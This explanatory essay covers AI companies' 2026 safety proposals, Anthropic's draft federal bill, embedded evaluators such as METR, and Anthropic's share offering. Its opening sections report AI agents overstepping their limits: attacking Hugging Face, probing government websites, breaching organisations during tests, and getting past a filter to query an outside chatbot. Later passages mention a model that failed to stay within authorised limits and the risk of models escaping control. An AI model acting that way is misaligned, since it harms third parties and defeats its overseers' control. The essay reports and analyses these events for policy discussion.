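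OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The attack was already public by then, so OpenAI could not have hidden it, though it could have kept quiet about whose agents they were.

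OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research study what had happened, and all three published reports on 26 August. METR's investigation, which it called "brief", covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. On 28 July, METR had outlined the questions that a thorough outside investigation should answer and the access it might need. Readers can use that outline to judge how much access OpenAI gave the investigators.

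Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, the first in April. It therefore kept quiet for at most four months, and for less if it didn't discover the breaches immediately. If the three organisations had noticed nothing, Anthropic could probably have stayed silent, which would make its disclosure better evidence of candour than OpenAI's. Anthropic also partly blamed its own test set-up, whereas Ahmadzai accuses AI companies of shifting that kind of blame onto their models.

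On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI reported this within five days. But the public didn't learn until late September that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

According to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), the research firm Transluce announced in October that AI agents had tried to break into a Canadian government website. The attempts resembled earlier activity that Transluce had attributed to OpenAI, but this time the firm was not confident enough to blame OpenAI. Canada found no sign that anyone had got in. Outsiders can sometimes detect such attempts, but the company that ran the agents has the records that would identify it.

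### Whom the proposals would bind

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wanted a pause to keep superhuman systems from escaping their makers' control. Staff also signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Such a letter isn't binding, but it can have influence if the people who sign it are ready to leave, as OpenAI's employees were in 2023.

OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September. Three days later Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing three steps: evaluators working inside each company, coordination between companies on how fast they advance, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman agreed with the essay and promised OpenAI would do the same.

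*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage on evaluators. The evaluators would have roughly an employee's access, check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

Verification is important because a company that slows down alone loses customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a six-month slowdown costs a company 5% of its sales if its rivals slow down too and 30% if they don't. A company willing to accept an expected loss of 10% must be at least 80% sure that its rivals will keep their word. Evaluators inside every company might give it that much confidence.

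But they would have to reveal something about each company's pace, which is what companies most want to hide. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information. An evaluator could still publish only its verdict that a company had kept its promise, if rivals trusted the evaluator enough to act on it. Competition law is another obstacle because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back what they sell, so a pact between companies may need the government's approval.

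On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

| Proposal | Whom it binds | What happens if a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff letter | Nobody | Nothing, unless staff leave |
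| Evaluators inside companies | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promises | Bad publicity |
| OpenAI's call for national rules | Nobody until Congress acts | Depends on the law |
| White House accord | The six companies, voluntarily | Bad publicity and perhaps an angry president |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers of the most powerful models, if Congress passes it | A judge could suspend a model |

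### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress a draft bill on advanced AI. The bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish safety frameworks and reports, protect whistleblowers and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. Evaluators registered with the department would examine the companies periodically. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

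CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes how the government could stop a model under the bill. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend its development, release or internal use.

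The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that a model likely to kill only a few people would fall below the threshold, and that the list leaves out other harms such as fraud.

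The threshold concerns risk, so the government could suspend a model before 50 people died. But it could produce odd results. The government could not suspend a model certain to cause $900 million in damage, yet it might be able to suspend one with a 10% chance of causing $5 billion, if a judge considered that chance foreseeable and imminent. If the law counted each incident separately, 40 cyberattacks costing $100 million each would not meet the threshold either.

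Business Today reports that the wording of Anthropic's draft mirrors Californian laws, including SB 53. SB 53 is mainly about disclosure, so a high threshold in that law means less paperwork. In Anthropic's draft, the same threshold would limit when the government may act.

Anthropic had a particular reason to want such a limit. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February, and in June the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Under the draft, officials would have needed a judge's order. Anthropic may have wanted courts involved because it feared arbitrary government, because it wanted to keep selling, or both. The requirement would also benefit the public by making it harder for a president to use safety as an excuse to punish a company he dislikes, but it would slow the government's response in a real emergency.

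The draft would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and the reporting of critical incidents, which are much the same subjects the original FRONTIER Act covers. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says this contradicts Anthropic's statement in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". That is true only if the proposed federal law is weak. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading companies had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

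A weak national law is the more worrying possibility for states that have already acted. California could lose parts of SB 53 and get similar-looking federal duties enforced by a single department. If that department's leaders did not want to enforce them, a state could no longer step in on those subjects. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that the draft contained proposals the company had been promoting openly to federal and state lawmakers since June, and that the draft would let the government block dangerous models. No federal AI law gave it that power at the time.

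The companies disagreed on state law. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill that would exempt developers from liability if their models caused 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic opposed it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic also disagreed with other technology companies over a Massachusetts proposal to make developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

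### What the companies gave up and what they could gain

OpenAI gave up more than any other company, as far as outsiders can see. In August it began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning it uses to prepare models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September it announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models whenever they use tools. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

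| Company | Costly acts | Share sales | State law | Smaller rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused training in August and September; shelved GPT-6.1 Astra's release | Planned a listing; reportedly sought at least $30 billion from investors | Wanted national rules; backed the Illinois liability bill | National rules could cost them proportionally more |
| Anthropic | Halted outside cyber tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks; let METR publish findings without a veto | Listed in November | Draft bill would override some state rules; opposed the Illinois bill | Draft covers only the most powerful models, so it would burden mainly those catching up |
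| Meta | Delayed a Muse model over safety and security | Already listed | Funded a super PAC partly to counter state rules | No obvious gain; Mark Zuckerberg implied that a general slowdown was unnecessary |

A purely self-interested company would probably have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra too. Reuters reported that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Suppose that delaying the model cost $2 billion in sales, and that a serious incident after release would have cut OpenAI's value by 5%, or $70 billion. Delay would then make financial sense if the chance of such an incident were above about 3% (2 divided by 70). The cost and the 5% fall are invented, but with so much value at stake, even a small chance of disaster justifies a long delay on commercial grounds.

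The same reasoning explains most of the pauses. Any sensible business would pause to find out how its agents had broken into another company, if only because its customers and their lawyers would ask. Signing the accord had few drawbacks, and refusing would have annoyed the president. OpenAI also had little to gain by denying its part in the Hugging Face attack, since an outside investigation might have traced the agents to it anyway.

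Anthropic's draft bill is also consistent with self-interest. It would set a national standard, weaken some state laws and protect Anthropic from another sudden suspension. Only the duties to test models and submit to evaluation would be a burden on the company, and it already did much of that work.

Two of Anthropic's acts are harder to explain this way. It gave up the power to block METR's findings, which left it open to a damaging report just as it prepared to sell shares. Amodei also called for a slowdown and warned that a group of AI agents could take over "the entire internet" within six to 12 months. Investors who hope to profit from rapid growth do not normally want the chief executive to call for less of it, and talk of slower development did worry owners of AI shares that autumn.

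However, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down together, which would leave Anthropic's competitive position roughly unchanged. A joint slowdown would also save every company money on computing power, and a reputation for care may be worth more to Anthropic than to any competitor. His call is moderate evidence that he means it, but a long slowdown by Anthropic alone would be much stronger evidence.

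### The replies from Washington and elsewhere

Trump dismissed the warnings as a "HOAX" designed to help China. David Sacks, who by then co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, mocked the proposed regulator as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where American drivers queue for licences. The comparison would suit the licensing agency that Altman proposed in 2023, but not Anthropic's draft, under which a company could release a model without permission unless the government persuaded a judge to stop it. Sacks's worry about slow officials does apply to a rule requiring every new model to pass an outside test before release.

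*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, said the companies stood to gain influence before the midterm elections and money from the planned share listings. Experts and former government evaluators told the agency that the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. According to the report, the companies used Coxon's resignation to present themselves as cautious leaders, though they were offering evaluators rather than the pause he had wanted.

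Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, repeated the older complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from present dangers. She said the debate had returned to existential risk, and pointed out that armies already use AI systems to kill people. The report also lists hacking incidents among the subjects that such talk pushes aside. This is less persuasive, because those incidents had made the warnings convincing, and Amodei's evaluators were supposed to report them.

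An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. That is true, so the share offering did not create the position, although it may have affected the timing. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed to the company's pause in training and said that safety starts with what companies do themselves. OpenAI representatives had also told reporters that they had discussed pausing with other companies, including Anthropic and Google, and that the labs needed independent auditors if the government would not regulate.

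In Congress, members of both parties wanted to do more than the companies had asked. Mother Jones describes proposals to tax AI companies heavily, pause the development of the most advanced models and create a cabinet-level department for AI. It also found that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, wrote that the leaked draft bill had put Anthropic on the defensive by 20 October. Democrats especially disliked any weakening of laws that California, Illinois and New York had passed.

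Around then, a headline from the financial news service Newsquawk relayed a Punchbowl report, based on unnamed sources, that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. If the report is right, one company's objections could delay a bill backed by the Senate's Republican leader, which may matter more than the backlash. It is unclear from the headline whether Anthropic thought the bill too strict or too weak, and that would affect what we can infer about its motives.

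After the elections, according to an Axios report quoted by PJ Media, executives knew regulation had no chance of passing for now but still wanted to shape the laws politicians would turn to after a first catastrophe. Many insiders expected a major event, most likely a cyberattack, within six to 12 months. PJ Media's conservative commentator admires the companies for cooperating so well.

Preparing a bill in advance is sensible, because laws written in a panic are often bad. It is also a clear example of influence through information. If a disaster comes, frightened legislators will have a few weeks to act and will use an existing text that the companies helped write. The companies' opponents could also prepare bills, and members of Congress had drafted stricter ones.

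### How the evaluators moved in

Outside evaluation was the part of the September proposals that companies could deliver without Congress. Reuters reported in the week of 12 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A source said Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October METR publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about what they had withheld.

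The next day Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, and if Anthropic requires a cut, METR can publicly dispute it as long as it does not reveal what the cut contained.

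Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the design of its models from the six evaluators because they may also work for other companies, and it fears leaks. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The evaluators are not allowed to share their work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Some of this caution is reasonable, since METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public AI models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

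Anthropic planned three levels of access for evaluators. Only METR had the highest, and the others got much less. An evaluator at the lowest level does a narrow study and needs Anthropic's approval to publish it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started at this level by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. An evaluator at the middle level gets more information and can publish without approval, subject to cuts it may dispute.

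According to Anthropic, the signatories of the White House accord promised to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". A company could apparently keep that promise by using evaluators at the lowest level, whose reports it can block. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* notes that OpenAI had promised an arrangement similar to METR's with Anthropic. The accord does not seem to require such an arrangement from Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI.

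Anthropic had also chosen the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, 14 times what METR had raised in its latest funding round. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it benefits when they trust the technology and may find it awkward to declare a leading supplier's model unsafe. Anthropic conceded that nobody had yet settled how to pay for independent evaluation or what evaluators should be allowed to see.

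Gyges thinks METR could not check Anthropic even with good access, because it is too close to the company, has too few people, and has only the authority that Anthropic lets it keep. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant would normally have to step aside from an audit if she had lived with or dated people in the firm, and Gyges doubts that METR would meet that standard.

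His point about authority is the most serious. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for a government that can punish the bank, and the bank cannot dismiss her, whereas METR can only publish its findings. That may be enough while Anthropic cares about its reputation, because throwing out METR would itself be damaging news. It is less clear that it would be enough when the company badly wants to do something dangerous, which is the situation the evaluators exist for.

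Three weeks later METR published its study of research at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had cut the analysis of bottlenecks, and according to the study, the cuts included most of the evidence METR found most informative about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

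For this study, Anthropic had the right to cut any non-public information, not only the narrow categories it had announced in October. Its stated reason, that the information could give rivals a faster way to improve their models, is hard to judge because both someone who fears a race and someone who wants to win it would have reason to avoid that.

METR added that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points where experts might disagree most. But they know that the gap exists and roughly where it is, because METR insisted on the right to tell them. Before 2026, outsiders usually learned about such gaps from leaks, if at all.

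### The trade commission and the share offering

The Federal Trade Commission had also opened an industry-wide inquiry that included Anthropic and OpenAI, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so Amodei's essay cannot have prompted it. If the companies knew about the inquiry in September, they had one more reason to look careful. Unlike an evaluator who works by invitation, the commission has the legal power to demand internal documents. Memos about why and when a company chose to warn the public would be better evidence of its motives than anything it has published.

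Trump's plans for oversight were vaguer. He had said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

Primack's *Anthropic files for its IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic filed publicly for its share offering on 26 October. This was six weeks after Amodei's essay and ten days after the draft bill leaked. The company had hoped to sell shares at $70 to $78 each and sold 956 million at $83. WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) puts the total raised at more than $107 billion, including private sales of $26 billion to investors such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The $83 price valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion. Trading began on 19 November.

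Investors paid more than Anthropic had asked, even though the Nasdaq had fallen by more than 11% since early October. Calls for a slower pace evidently did not ruin the sale. Perhaps investors liked Anthropic's careful reputation, or perhaps they did not believe a slowdown was coming. They could also see from the accounts that revenue had grown by 1,300% to $16.3 billion in the first half of the year. We can't tell from the price how much each of these mattered.

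The seven founders sold more than 23 million of their own shares for about $1.9 billion. If each still owned about 1.8% of the company, as Forbes had estimated, they sold roughly 1% of their holdings. Founders rarely sell much in a first offering, so the small sale is poor evidence of what they expect from AI. But it means almost all their wealth still depends on a company whose chief executive wants the industry to slow down.

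Since the offering, American law has also required Anthropic, as a listed company, to tell its shareholders about events that would significantly affect the value of their shares. In July Anthropic could largely choose when to reveal that its models had breached three organisations. Investors can now sue if the company hides a similar incident that is serious enough to affect the share price.
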